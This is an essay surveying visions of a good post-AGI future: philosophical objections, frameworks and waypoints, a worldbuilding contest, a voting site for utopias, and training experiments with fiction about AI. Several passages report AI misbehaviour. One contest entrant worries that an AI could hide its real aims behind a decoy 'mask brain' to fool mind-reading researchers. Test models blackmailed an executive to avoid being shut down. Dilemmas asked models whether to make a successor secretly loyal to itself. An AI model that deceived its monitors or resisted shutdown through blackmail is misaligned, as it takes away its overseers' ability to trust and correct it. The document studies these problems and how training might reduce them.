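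Reaching the goal also takes a long time, and people may change their minds about it on the way. The steps they have already taken may then turn out to lead in the wrong direction. Planners can protect the original goal only by suppressing criticism, which is how benevolent people end up running a tyranny. Popper's advice was to attack the worst existing evils directly and leave happiness to private life. Such reforms could still be ambitious. He suggested a minimum income for everybody, and saw no reason why an international police force shouldn't work.

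In *A Message to the 21st Century* (2014), which he wrote for a university ceremony in 1994, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that anyone who really believes in a perfect society must think any sacrifice for it is justified. He blamed this belief for the worst crimes of the twentieth century.

Berlin thought the belief was false as well as dangerous, because good things conflict. Complete liberty would let the strong prey on the weak, and justice isn't fully compatible with mercy. A patient who learns that they have an incurable disease knows more but isn't any happier. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he imagines one person who always tells the truth and another who thinks it is sometimes too painful, and says neither has to be mistaken. If Berlin is right, no society could have everything people value, however advanced its technology, and people can only trade some of one good for some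 of another. He admitted that this view might not inspire idealistic young people.

Karnofsky isn't convinced that any of this is a reason to avoid the subject, although he says he doesn't know Popper's and Berlin's arguments well. Many people have strong views about what the law should forbid today and think politics is worth fighting over, but hardly anyone concludes from this that people should stop discussing policy. He opposes the idea that the end justifies the means, whether the end is near or far away, but considers that a separate question from what a good future would look like.

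He is right that describing a society is different from forcing people into it. Bellamy's admirers responded to his detailed utopia by founding societies. Marx, whose writings Berlin considered influential, refused to describe communism in any detail and mocked people who wrote recipes for the cookshops of the future. His vagueness didn't restrain anyone, and it may even have helped the tyrants, since nobody could point to a passage that ruled out labour camps.

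But Karnofsky's comparison with ordinary politics leaves out part of Berlin's point. A tax reform has limited benefits, so even its keenest supporters would abandon it if it did enough harm. The benefits of a perfect society that lasts for ever have no such limit, so they can seem to justify any harm. People who study the far future often consider benefits this large. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that, on some moral views, a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of a very good one. They say that such views can seem fanatical, and that someone might think it very wrong to take this gamble on other people's behalf even if it were the better prospect.

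### Being wrong about what is good

The best reason not to commit to a destination is that we may be mistaken about what is good. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, cruel punishments or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims didn't think these practices were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a future society could be rich, peaceful and free and still make equally serious mistakes.

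They measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best future humanity could achieve if things went exceptionally well has a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain is as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction. Anything above 0.5 is "mostly great", and anything above 0.9 is a eutopia, a narrower meaning than Sargent gave the word.

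Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended and nature has recovered. Most people would surely prefer this to a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill share that intuition, but think it is probably wrong.

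One of their reasons is that even this society could get something important wrong without noticing. It might own billions of conscious digital beings and treat them as software. If it gave them the vote, they might soon outnumber humans and control everything, which would be a disaster if human values are especially important. It might design people who feel constant bliss but have no friendships or achievements, or people who have friendships and achievements but no bliss, and philosophers disagree about which would be a waste. It might let whoever reached other stars first keep them. On most of these questions, no option is safe under every reasonable moral view.

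Any one such mistake could ruin the future if the important factors in its value are multiplied together rather than added up. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person who has a good job, loving friends and severe depression. That person has only one serious problem, but their life may be much closer to an average one than to the best. A world of happy, free people who were all clones of each other might fall short in the same way.

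Suppose ten things matter, and a society achieves 80% of what is possible on each. The average is 80%, but the product is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To reach half of the possible value, the society would need about 93% on all ten, and a eutopia would require about 99%. A single low score can cause most of the loss. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, five scores are between 87% and 99% and a sixth is 3%. The average is 78% and the product is 2%.

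They also imagine that each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the expected value of the future is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. A future better than three-quarters of the others reaches only 3.4%.

Their other argument concerns scale. Humanity could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies, so if twice as many happy people are twice as good, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what is possible. Some moral views avoid this conclusion by capping how good a future can be. But if such a view counts good and bad things separately, a tiny proportion of suffering, spread across enough stars, could cancel most of the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that a mostly great future is easy to reach on only a narrow group of views, which have their own problems, including a tendency to favour extinction.

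The Culture fails by the standard of scale, because its people use only a tiny part of one galaxy. Many readers will therefore doubt the standard rather than the Culture. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse himself warns that calling a future a tiny fraction of the best makes it sound barren, when it might be marvellous compared with anything people have known.

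One weakness of the product model is that its results depend heavily on how someone counts the factors. If health scores 80% as one factor, splitting it into physical and mental health at 80% each gives 64%, although nothing about the society has changed. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* notes that with hundreds of factors, an average future might achieve something like 10⁻²⁰ of the best one. Improving the future would then be astronomically more important than surviving to see it, which looks more like a fault in the model than a discovery about ethics.

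The same essay objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never represent a future worse than extinction, such as one that spreads suffering animals across the galaxy. Allowing negative factors wouldn't solve this, because two of them multiply to a positive number, so a society cruel to both animals and digital beings would count as good.

The factors probably aren't independent, either. If ten independent factors are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected value of their product is 1 in 1,024. If they all succeed or fail together, it is a half, even though each factor is no more likely to go well. A society wise enough to treat digital beings properly would probably handle other moral questions well too. Moorhouse made this point in the discussion of the summary he wrote with MacAskill.

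Carl Shulman, who has written about the long-term effects of AI for many years, raised a different problem in the same discussion. If value is that fragile, later people will get many factors wrong whatever anyone does now. A heroic effort might raise the future's value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best possible. He thinks it makes more sense to concentrate on worlds where wealth, knowledge and bargaining tend to put things right, and to stop a dictator or rogue AI from wrecking them. MacAskill replied that Shulman would be right if there were a hundred factors, but that if there were only five, a society might already have four of them right, and fixing the last would be worth a great deal.

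The exact percentages therefore mean very little. It still seems that people could be rich, free and contented in a society that had made a terrible mistake. This is a strong reason not to commit to any one description today, but a much weaker reason not to write any. Moorhouse and MacAskill found many of their possible mistakes by imagining a particular society and asking what might be wrong with it. They also think that people will only hit a narrow target if somebody aims for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to fly. Those engineers also drew many designs that didn't work, and descriptions of a good future may likewise be useful even if most are wrong.

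### Frameworks for many ways of life

If people want incompatible things, and any of them may be mistaken, one solution is to let them live differently. Berlin was drawn to something like this. The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom* explains that he valued freedom from interference so highly partly because he believed people's goals can be irreconcilable.

Robert Nozick turned the idea into a utopia in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses, and asks whether one kind of society could be best for all of them. He proposes a minimal state that protects individual rights and enforces contracts. Within it, people can form and leave whatever communities they like. These communities can be much stricter than the state, as long as their members have chosen them.

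Scott Alexander's Archipelago, a thought experiment from 2014, is a more colourful version. A wizard reveals a chain of unknown islands and gives a ship to any group of like-minded people who want to settle one. Religious conservatives can ban whatever they consider sinful on their island, and radicals can run theirs on the opposite principles. A central government stops the islands from invading or polluting each other, protects everyone's right to leave, and makes sure children hear about the other islands.

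These proposals need much less agreement than a single utopia does. A socialist and a libertarian can both accept the Archipelago without either converting the other, which removes the reason Popper's planners would have to crush their opponents. Frameworks also let people learn which communities work, because members will leave one that sounded good but is miserable to live in. And they limit superintelligences. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes the underlying principle as a ban on domination, which applies even to an AI that is sure it has found the correct values.

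Their main weakness, which Palmer's Hives share, is an enforcer that nobody can leave. Liberals can reply that people already live under states they can't opt out of, and that most people cope. But if a superintelligence enforced the right to leave, its subjects would depend on its goodwill, just as the Culture's humans depend on the goodwill of the Minds.

Enforcers would also have to make moral judgements that the framework was supposed to avoid. Today they might have to decide whether a strict religious school protects a community's way of life or traps its children. The question becomes harder with digital minds. The survey mentions that a community could create people who are free to leave but never want to, however badly their lives are going. To stop this, enforcers would have to decide what kinds of mind people may create, which requires some view about what makes a life good.

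The survey still favors frameworks, though it accepts that a permanent rule against imposing values is itself a permanent value. One partial answer is to treat the rule like a constitution, which people can change if a broad enough majority agrees. If we have to lock something in, the survey favors the arrangement whose mistakes are easiest to correct.

### Waypoints

Unlike a framework, which might last forever, a waypoint is meant to be temporary. The best-known proposed waypoint is the long reflection, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have both promoted. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needs to debate what the best future would be before making the big decisions.

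MacAskill now prefers a more general idea called viatopia, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares society to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but can see that a good education would help. A viatopia would probably have material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and good ways of avoiding war. Its people would also be willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments would tend to win. The long reflection is one possible viatopia.

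Waypoints make more allowance for moral error than frameworks do. From Plato onwards, thinkers have designed societies that later generations found appalling, and MacAskill sees no reason to expect our designs to be better. If a mistake would be permanent, a delay might do little harm by comparison. People who disagree about nearly everything could also support the same waypoint, because each expects to win the argument or at least get a hearing.

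However, waiting is safe only if the world is safe in the meantime. If the risk of a permanent catastrophe were 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of surviving a thousand years of reflection. To reduce the risk further, it might need a strong form of global government, rules about human enhancement, and control over who can build powerful AI or settle other stars. These are large decisions that are hard to reverse, and they are what the reflection was supposed to be about. For example, the first space settlers might be able to hold nearly everything they reach, so an authority would have to stop them while the debate continued, and it might not want to give up its power afterwards.

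Viatopia is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't require everybody to stop and think. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests more modest steps, such as preventing an autocracy after AGI and delaying events that might force civilisation onto a single path. But MacAskill wants a viatopia to keep many futures possible and also to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, and these aims are in tension. Supporters of waypoints also haven't answered two questions raised in the survey: what would stop a temporary state from slowly becoming permanent, and who would decide that the reflection had finished.

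### The other families

The survey describes several other kinds of vision and treats them as ideas to combine. One is that abundance will make people cooperate. If AI makes everyone vastly richer, a fight over a slightly bigger share is hardly worth the risk, and AI agents could negotiate deals that would take humans too long. This works best if defending things takes fewer resources than stealing them. The period before the abundance arrives would still be dangerous, because people might rush to gain an advantage.

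Another family of proposals would hand the thinking to AI. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and act only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree. This resembles a long reflection carried out by a machine, but nobody has a straightforward way to check whether the machine's answer is what people would have concluded. Other versions would give each person their own AI to represent their wishes and bargain with other people's AIs, though an AI that represents someone's preferences could also shape them without that person noticing.

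The remaining two are closer to destinations. In a bargain with AIs, humanity accepts a limited part of the universe and the AIs take the rest. Humans would need leverage to get such a deal and a reason to trust it. According to the survey, anyone who could read an AI's mind well enough to trust it could probably have built an aligned one.

The last proposal divides space into nested regions. People who care about their families, parties or sacred places mostly want things on or near the Earth. Others want to create as much value as possible anywhere, and would be happy with distant galaxies. Each side could get about 99% of what it wants. This is an unusually optimistic answer to Berlin, since some values clash much less when their supporters want different places. The proposal wouldn't help two groups who want the same place, and it would fail if one side controlled the division or wanted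 everything.

### Whether the pictures can wait

Frameworks and waypoints let people act without everyone first agreeing on one picture of the future. This is an advantage because people rarely agree on one, and some who were certain of theirs have behaved badly.

Frameworks and waypoints still require descriptions of particular futures. It is hard to tell who could actually use a right to leave without describing a particular community, including its schools, debts and digital children. Palmer's novels test a framework in this way and reveal a problem, secret assassinations, that the principle alone doesn't suggest. The designers of a waypoint can't keep every option open, because leaving the galaxies empty and filling them are both choices, so they need some idea of which options might be worth having.

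It is also unclear whether anyone would want to live under arrangements that are so hard to picture. The survey deliberately leaves out detailed descriptions of daily life. Its author considers them valuable but a separate exercise, and would like other people to write more of them. If asked to choose a final state, the author would pick some version of the nested regions, partly because that proposal sketches what each region might be like.

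Frameworks and waypoints postpone the choice of a destination, perhaps wisely, but people have to start describing possible destinations long before anyone chooses one. If a long reflection ever takes place, its participants will need options to compare, and they would do better with many detailed societies that others have already criticized than if they had to invent them from scratch in limited time.

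## Deliberate attempts to produce more visions, and their results

One way to get more descriptions of good futures is to pay for them. In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, announced a contest for plausible worlds with AGI that people would want to live in. It hoped to get people thinking more positively about the future. It also wanted ideas for its policy work, new collaborators, and a hopeful message to accompany its warnings.

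### A contest set in 2045

Every entry was set in 2045, in a world where AGI had existed for at least five years. AI was transforming one sector after another, but there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes. The United States, the European Union and China kept an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America were rising fast. In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest*, Yelizarova said that 2045 is easy to imagine because most of us will still be alive then.

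Each team wrote a timeline with at least two events and one statistic for every year from 2022, so a complete timeline needed nearly 50 events. Each team also wrote two short stories about a day in somebody's life, made a picture, video or piece of music, and answered 14 questions. Some of the questions were awkward, since teams had to explain how AGI had stayed safe, who made national decisions, how long the richest 1% and the poorest 20% lived, and which human rights people enjoyed less than in 2022. Teams couldn't satisfy these rules with only a list of benefits or a story that skipped the transition.

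According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams with 352 people from 44 countries entered, and 20 became finalists. Wagner's *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest* gives a similar figure, about 150 submissions. The total prize money is unclear, because the announcement promised more than $100,000 but lists prizes that add up to at most $70,000 (one of $20,000, two of $10,000, five of $2,000, ten of $1,000 and up to five discretionary ones of $2,000).

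Several readers of the announcement objected to the ground rules. They expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, so they found it absurd that the same great powers would still be balancing each other five years after AGI. One accused the institute of asking for propaganda. An organiser replied that they wanted a scenario that was interesting but not too interesting, and had tried to change one thing at a time. The organiser also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which then gave about a 20% chance that the gap between AGI and superintelligence would last more than five years.

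Another reader defended the rules, arguing that people who had solved alignment might ask their AI to change the world slowly so that they could get used to it. On this view, the contest's 2045 is a stage on the way to something stranger, so the entries describe something closer to a transition than to an end state like the Culture.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, had a more practical objection. He asked readers to imagine a similar contest in January 2020 for optimistic stories about Covid. Writers would make the virus less infectious and the vaccines better than they were. A government that took its policies from these stories might choose lockdowns harsh enough to hurt people but too weak to stop the virus. He thought entrants should be realistic about the facts nobody can change, and reach a good outcome only through things people could do, however difficult.

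This seems right, and it applies to any account of a transition. An organiser agreed and said they would consider changing the rules. One finalist later admitted making a set of political reforms look effortless and inevitable. The same finalist was surprised by how gloomy many of the other worlds were, with a lot of sinister corporations and climate crises, even though the rules required a world that was not dystopian. Many contestants also didn't seem to realise that alignment was difficult. So money and strict instructions produced plenty of detail, but they didn't reliably produce a good future or a believable way of reaching it.

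### Three of the winners

The first prize went to *To Light*, by Mako Yass, a programmer from Auckland who calls himself a "stray philosopher-designer". In his world, researchers prepare tools for reading an AI's beliefs before anyone builds AGI. The tools search the AI's memory for patterns that match well-known facts, and use those to work out how it stores everything else. The researchers can then find out what it expects to happen, such as whether anything like a human would still be walking around in 100 years if the AI had free access to the internet. If the answer is no, they can take this prediction to world leaders, who are frightened enough to stop racing each other. Every advanced AI laboratory has to join one global alliance, which builds an aligned superintelligence.

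Life then improves very quickly. An AI-designed pill greatly extends lives and eradicates most human diseases, according to the Future of Life Institute. One of the two stories takes place at a retreat for people who avoid screens. Some of them distrust the pill and name it after a flesh-eating fungus, and Yass expects many people to refuse it because of rumours like this and die as a result. Later, people can have their brains made much tougher, and accidents become the only involuntary cause of death.

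Yass published a long list of doubts about his own entry. The worst was that an AI that expects researchers to read its mind could build a large, innocent "mask brain" for them to find, and hide its real aims in a small "shadow brain" that waits until nobody is looking. He didn't know how to prevent this. He also admitted that part of his timeline was a joke, in which delegates take one relaxed week to agree on how to combine everybody's preferences. He hadn't wanted to predict endless conflict in case the prediction helped cause it. His plan might scare people in time, which is more than most novels offer, but it mostly doesn't show how the alliance solves alignment.

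*Core Central*, which shared second place, came from seven researchers at two Cambridge centres. One of those centres, CSER, calls the world "Meraki" in its summary, *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). In this world, an AI called Core Central oversees the administration of nearly the whole planet. It runs on the largest supercomputer ever built, which is underground in an unclaimed part of Antarctica. Its subordinate Cores, some continental or regional and others specialised for different parts of society, are largely autonomous because no single machine could process everything or communicate fast enough.

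Most people hardly notice the Cores, which are too alien to talk to. They deal instead with Avatars, cheerful AIs that often have bodies and work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. People need to work less and less, and many spend the free time on education or hobbies. The Cores also look for good local ideas about healthcare or equality and help them spread.

A new United Nations agency, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, makes sure that Core Central takes account of many cultures and values. It employs both humans and Avatars. But an AI system created the agency, and the Avatars constantly receive instructions from the Cores, so some of the inspectors take orders from the system they inspect. The Culture has much the same problem with its votes, which the Minds count and carry out. The Culture novels may have influenced this world, since the notes for its episode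 of *Imagine A World*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast about the winners, list the series among the works mentioned. According to the summary, AGI arrived safely mainly because funding for alignment increased vastly from the late 2020s, but the summary doesn't explain what the researchers discovered.

*Hall of Mirrors*, one of the third-prize winners, is a much stranger choice for a contest about good futures. Its only AGI, Siren, belongs to DeepMind, which keeps it heavily quarantined and releases little from it except some music and a few books. Less general AIs have changed everything else. Energy is practically free, travel is cheap and medicine is much better, but people live in separate media bubbles and can't agree on what is real. The largest bubble is Chinese and roughly Confucian. The second largest may consist of hundreds of millions of people trapped in pornographic worlds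 and more or less controlled by AI. Most office work now consists of office politics, and workers recover from it with AI therapy.

The main author was Michael Vassar, a former president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* about his world, he said it was extremely contrived for AGI to arrive even as fast as it does in his story, and for people to handle it well enough to have "more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival". His best guess was that humanity would survive, but only because AGI would come much more slowly. The contest required AGI by 2040, so one of the winning entries described a future that its main author thought people would almost certainly not live to see on that schedule.

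Still, Vassar wanted to show that someone could seriously attempt a future both realistic and optimistic, and the judges apparently thought he succeeded. His world is specific, but whether it is good depends on how much a reader minds being happy inside an illusion.

### What happened to the worlds

The institute interviewed the creators of eight winning worlds for its podcast and said in each episode that it didn't endorse their ideas. The launch announcement had also mentioned working with screenwriters or placing the stories in major publications. The podcast seems to have been the main result, and its audience may have been small. One hosting site showed 31 plays of the *Hall of Mirrors* episode about a year after release, though most listeners probably used other apps.

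If every team followed the rules, the contest produced 288 stories about ordinary life in 2045. Hardly anyone now cites them as examples of a good future, though people still cite the Culture. The format may be part of the reason, because a thousand words is enough to describe a pleasant day but not to develop characters whom readers will remember years later. Readers also have to piece each world together from a timeline and a questionnaire.

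The institute later helped with a contest for television scripts. According to Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, the winner of the first round was about a town where AI serves everybody equally and a rare murder shakes the residents' faith in it. Other winning scripts imagined AI advisers equipped with Indigenous wisdom, and an Earth that recovers after AI moves heavy industry into space.

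The Foresight Institute, a research organisation, runs a similar project called Existential Hope. It teaches people to build their own worlds, with tools and lectures on subjects such as the psychology of hope and how to find weaknesses in an imagined future. Ada Palmer, the author of *Terra Ignota*, is one of the lecturers. Teaching might work better than a contest, since the people who want better visions seldom write as well as Palmer does, but training takes a long time to produce a famous novel.

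Meanwhile, the Future of Life Institute has put more effort into warnings. It promotes a broad coalition's statement against unsafe superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, who helped present the contest, has written a study arguing that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it to their builders. If he is right, the Antarctic supercomputer in *Core Central* would be very risky to build.

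### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, probably reached far more people than all the contest entries combined. Apart from its closing remarks on the Culture, it describes what could happen in the five to ten years after what he calls powerful AI arrives. This AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and millions of copies could work at 10 to 100 times human speed, like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

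He is most detailed about biology. He expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten, which might prevent nearly all infectious diseases, cure most cancers and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He says progress wouldn't be instant because experiments on living things take time, useful data can be scarce, and people and institutions slow things down. These details make his forecast easier to argue with than a simple promise to cure everything.

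The essay then covers mental health, poverty, politics and work, and he becomes less confident as he goes. He hopes poor countries' economies might grow by 20% a year, which would make them about six times as large in a decade. He doesn't think AI will automatically favour democracy, so he wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI and share the benefits with countries that join them. He thinks people will still find meaning in their relationships and projects when an AI could do everything better.

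He admits that he doesn't know how the economy would work in the long run, once AI can do nearly every job more cheaply than a person. He thinks a universal income might be part of the answer, but he expects society to need something stranger. He also says little about who would control the country of geniuses, although he runs one of the companies trying to build it. He deliberately leaves most of the dangers for another time. A reader of *UtopiaBench* objected that he makes separate claims about different parts of life without showing one coherent future. That seems fair. Someone could finish the essay with a good idea of what medicine might be like without knowing who would own their house or what they could do if an AI treated them unfairly.

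*The Adolescence of Technology* covers those dangers, including AIs that turn against people, dictators who use AI to seize power, and the loss of jobs. It gives a much fuller account of what could go wrong on the way, but doesn't extend the picture of what comes afterwards.

### Ranking utopias by vote

UtopiaBench, a league table of descriptions of the future, began in 2026 as a rough website that its creator asked Anthropic's AI, Claude, to build. Voters compare two descriptions at a time, and each description is rated separately on the three tests: good, specific and plausible. *Machines of Loving Grace* was soon at the top of the table.

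The site uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. After each comparison the winner takes points from the loser, and it takes more of them if the result was a surprise. If description A has rating R_A and description B has R_B, the chance that A wins should be:

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If the ratings are equal, A's chance of winning is 50%. With a 200-point lead it is 1/(1 + 10^−0.5), or about 76%, and with a 400-point lead it is 91%. If a single comparison can move a rating by at most 32 points, a favourite with a 200-point lead gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a loss, so its rating stays steady if it wins roughly three times out of four.

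Comparisons have an advantage over the five-point scale in Karnofsky's survey, because voters don't have to agree on what a 4 means. But comparisons only rank the submitted descriptions against each other, so one will come first even if all of them are bad.

Elo also assumes that each description has a single strength, which may not suit utopias. Suppose a third of voters rank a green utopia first, a futuristic one second and a religious one last. Another third rank them futuristic, religious, green, and the rest religious, green, futuristic. Green then beats futuristic, futuristic beats religious, and religious beats green, each by two votes to one. All three would end up with about the same rating, so the site would predict an even split in contests that one side wins by two to one.

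A more immediate problem with the early results was that Claude Opus 4.5 automatically scored new submissions. The creator disagreed with *Machines of Loving Grace* ranking first and didn't think much of the AI's voting or the list of submissions. One reader strongly opposed using a language model as a judge. The creator replied that it helped to get the site started and shouldn't matter much once more than a few people had voted, but was willing to switch it off. On the voting page, the same reader had also been unable to select the entries they had read.

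There is also a conflict of interest, because the chief executive of the company that made the judge wrote the winning essay. This may not have affected the result, since a long essay full of medical predictions could do well with any judge that rewards detail. But nobody could tell from the ranking alone, and a language model's ranking may not reflect the interests of a person choosing a future to live in.

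Someone else thought the AI's votes might be useful as a test of the AI's own values. They suggested asking the model which society it would choose if it didn't know which member it would be, or having it judge each society from several perspectives. This is a good idea, but it would measure the model's values more than the quality of the utopias. The site hasn't yet shown which visions most people prefer, and it would need many human voters to do so.

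### Whether hopeful stories change people's minds

These projects assume that fiction affects what people think about AI. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Scientific American that when the institute first started talking about AI risks, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. The magazine also reports a public opinion study by University of Texas at Austin researchers showing that entertainment strongly shapes how people see AI.

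That is some reason to think stories matter, but much weaker evidence that hopeful ones would help. In general it's hard to tell whether frightening films make people afraid of AI or people who are already afraid choose to watch them. Fear may also be easier to spread than hope. The robot city that Fernando and colleagues tested didn't motivate even the people who liked it.

Expectations can also affect how an AI behaves towards its user. The same article describes an MIT Media Lab study in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile exchange, and the chatbot then behaved as they had feared. A language model continues the conversation it is given, so a suspicious user may bring out a suspicious-sounding reply. This effect lasts for one conversation. A more ambitious idea is to change the stories the model learns from.

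### Five thousand novels about helpful AI

A hyperstition is an idea that helps to make itself true. Language models learn from text that includes stories in which AIs betray their makers, and they might pick up from these how an AI is supposed to behave. Amodei mentions this danger in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies*, an entry in a guide to AI safety research, estimates that one to ten people work on the problem full time.

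In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook proposed mass-producing stories about well-behaved AI to correct the balance in training data. He guessed that a typical set of training text had a trillion words, of which about a billion were fiction about AI. If the AI misbehaved in 70% of that fiction, there would be 700 million words of bad examples and 300 million of good ones. A model could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so doubling the good examples would cost about $7,000. Silverbook wrote that any alignment strategy that depends on the internet being nice is already doomed, but that it was still worth trying to shift the balance. He received $5,000 from a grants programme run by Scott Alexander's blog.

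Aaron Silverbook's *Silicon Morality Plays*, the first progress report, reported that five thousand novels were finished. If they were all 100,000 words long, they would raise the share of good examples in his estimate from 30% to 53%. Most retell existing plots. Huckleberry Finn, for example, has a supportive AI companion who doesn't turn evil. Silverbook chose old plots because the models were bad at ending stories at the right point and at keeping track of what was still unresolved. He also added three random storytelling clichés to each book for variety.

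The next batch was forty thousand shorter stories about invented angelic beings who are always good to humans. Researchers could train a model on these stories and then tell it that it was one of the beings, which might keep it from drawing on what it had already learned about AIs. Each story illustrated three principles from an Anthropic document on how its models should behave. According to *Special Persona Training*, the second report, some principles were hard to use. A story against racism seems to need a very racist villain, and the obvious antagonist for a story about preventing human extinction is somebody like "Doctor Apocalypse". Silverbook suspected the stories were far too repetitive for people to enjoy, but that training a model well would take much more repetition.

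In 2026 Hyperstition also held a contest for fiction written by AI. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* found the first results readable but not especially good, whereas ChatGPT rated them very highly, which is another reason to be careful with AI judges. The essayist Gwern Branwen thought the best entries might be worth rereading after careful editing. Contestants had asked for everything from martial arts comedy to creepy fairy tales, but many of the stories turned out to be allegories about AI, which none of the judges had expected. If models keep writing about AI, it may be hard to get them to imagine a society in which AI is just one part of people's lives.

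### What the training experiments found

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI changes how a model behaves. They trained several versions of a small language model (6.9 billion parameters) on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. They trained one version on ordinary text and another on text with nearly everything about AI removed. For two more, they added made-up documents, equal to about 1% of the total, in which AIs behave badly in one version and well in the other. They then gave each version 4,174 two-choice dilemmas, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself.

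Most of the dilemmas closely matched the added documents, but 1,503 did not. The models chose the bad option this often:

| Training text | Dilemmas that matched the documents | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Almost nothing about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Good examples therefore had a much bigger effect than bad ones, and their effect carried over to situations that the documents didn't cover. Much of the difference remained after further training turned the models into assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, at 21%. Tice and colleagues don't have a clear explanation,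 but they suggest that a model may unlearn bad behaviour more easily if it has seen a lot of it.

The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and picking the right answer is easier than behaving well for months. The added documents were mostly not novels. They included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and bits of science fiction, and nearly all of them dealt directly with what an AI did in a dangerous situation and why.

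Silverbook's stories did much worse. Tice and colleagues tried 5,219 of the novels and 28,872 of the stories about angelic beings, and reported negative results for training on fiction. Silverbook called the same experiment "mildly positive", because a model trained on stories about the beings and told that it was one did better than the ordinary model. But that model had also been trained on text with almost nothing about AI in it, which the table shows makes a large difference by itself, so the negative reading seems more accurate. Most of a novel is scenery, plot and other characters. Silverbook later became more pessimistic about using fiction to teach an AI good character.

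Anthropic had more success using stories to train larger models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used a test in which an AI learns from company emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Earlier models often tried to blackmail him. Training a model on both stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles Claude should follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories had nothing to do with blackmail. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, with a narrator who explained what the AI was thinking and how it stayed calm or set boundaries. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents cut bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

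The larger models may have been better at applying a story's lesson to a new situation, and these stories spent more time on the reasons for good behaviour. But stories weren't the most efficient method here either. In related tests, 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical problems reduced bad behaviour from 22% to about 1%. Practice at resisting temptation took about 85 million tokens to achieve the same reduction.

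Kutasov and colleagues think Claude learned to expect bad behaviour from AIs mostly through science fiction. Good stories helped, but that doesn't prove their explanation, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause. The model might have learned to blackmail from thrillers about human employees. The experiment by Tice and colleagues is better evidence, because removing text about AI did help, but they removed news and research along with the fiction.

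In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on 6,000 stories about helpful and dismissive people. The models picked up the traits of the characters who most resembled an AI assistant, even when the stories showed a character's preferences only through body language. Models may therefore learn less from the good behaviour of characters who are very unlike an assistant, which might include angelic beings and city-sized Minds.

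None of these stories has to describe a good society. Huckleberry Finn's new AI companion can be kind while the people around them keep slaves, and Silverbook placed his angelic beings in ancient Egypt, colonial Mexico and the Great Depression. A description of a good society can also set a bad example for an AI. *The Player of Games* is one of the best introductions to the Culture, but its plot depends on a machine blackmailing a man for a good cause. That is very close to what Anthropic was trying to train Claude not to do.

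## What a useful description would have to contain

Entrants in the 2022 worldbuilding contest had to answer awkward questions, such as how AGI had stayed safe, which made their worlds more specific than most essays about the future. A longer list of questions could help anyone who writes or judges a goal-state description. The eight below are a synthesis, since no single source proposes them as a set, but each comes from a gap in an existing vision:

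1. Who holds power, and how can people remove them?
2. Who sets the AIs' aims, and who checks them?
3. How do people share goods that abundance can't multiply, such as status, attention and particular places?
4. Who may create new minds, and how many?
5. What do people do, and why does it matter to them?
6. How do communities with incompatible values live alongside each other?
7. How does the society find and correct its own mistakes?
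8. How does the world get there?

### The gaps behind the questions

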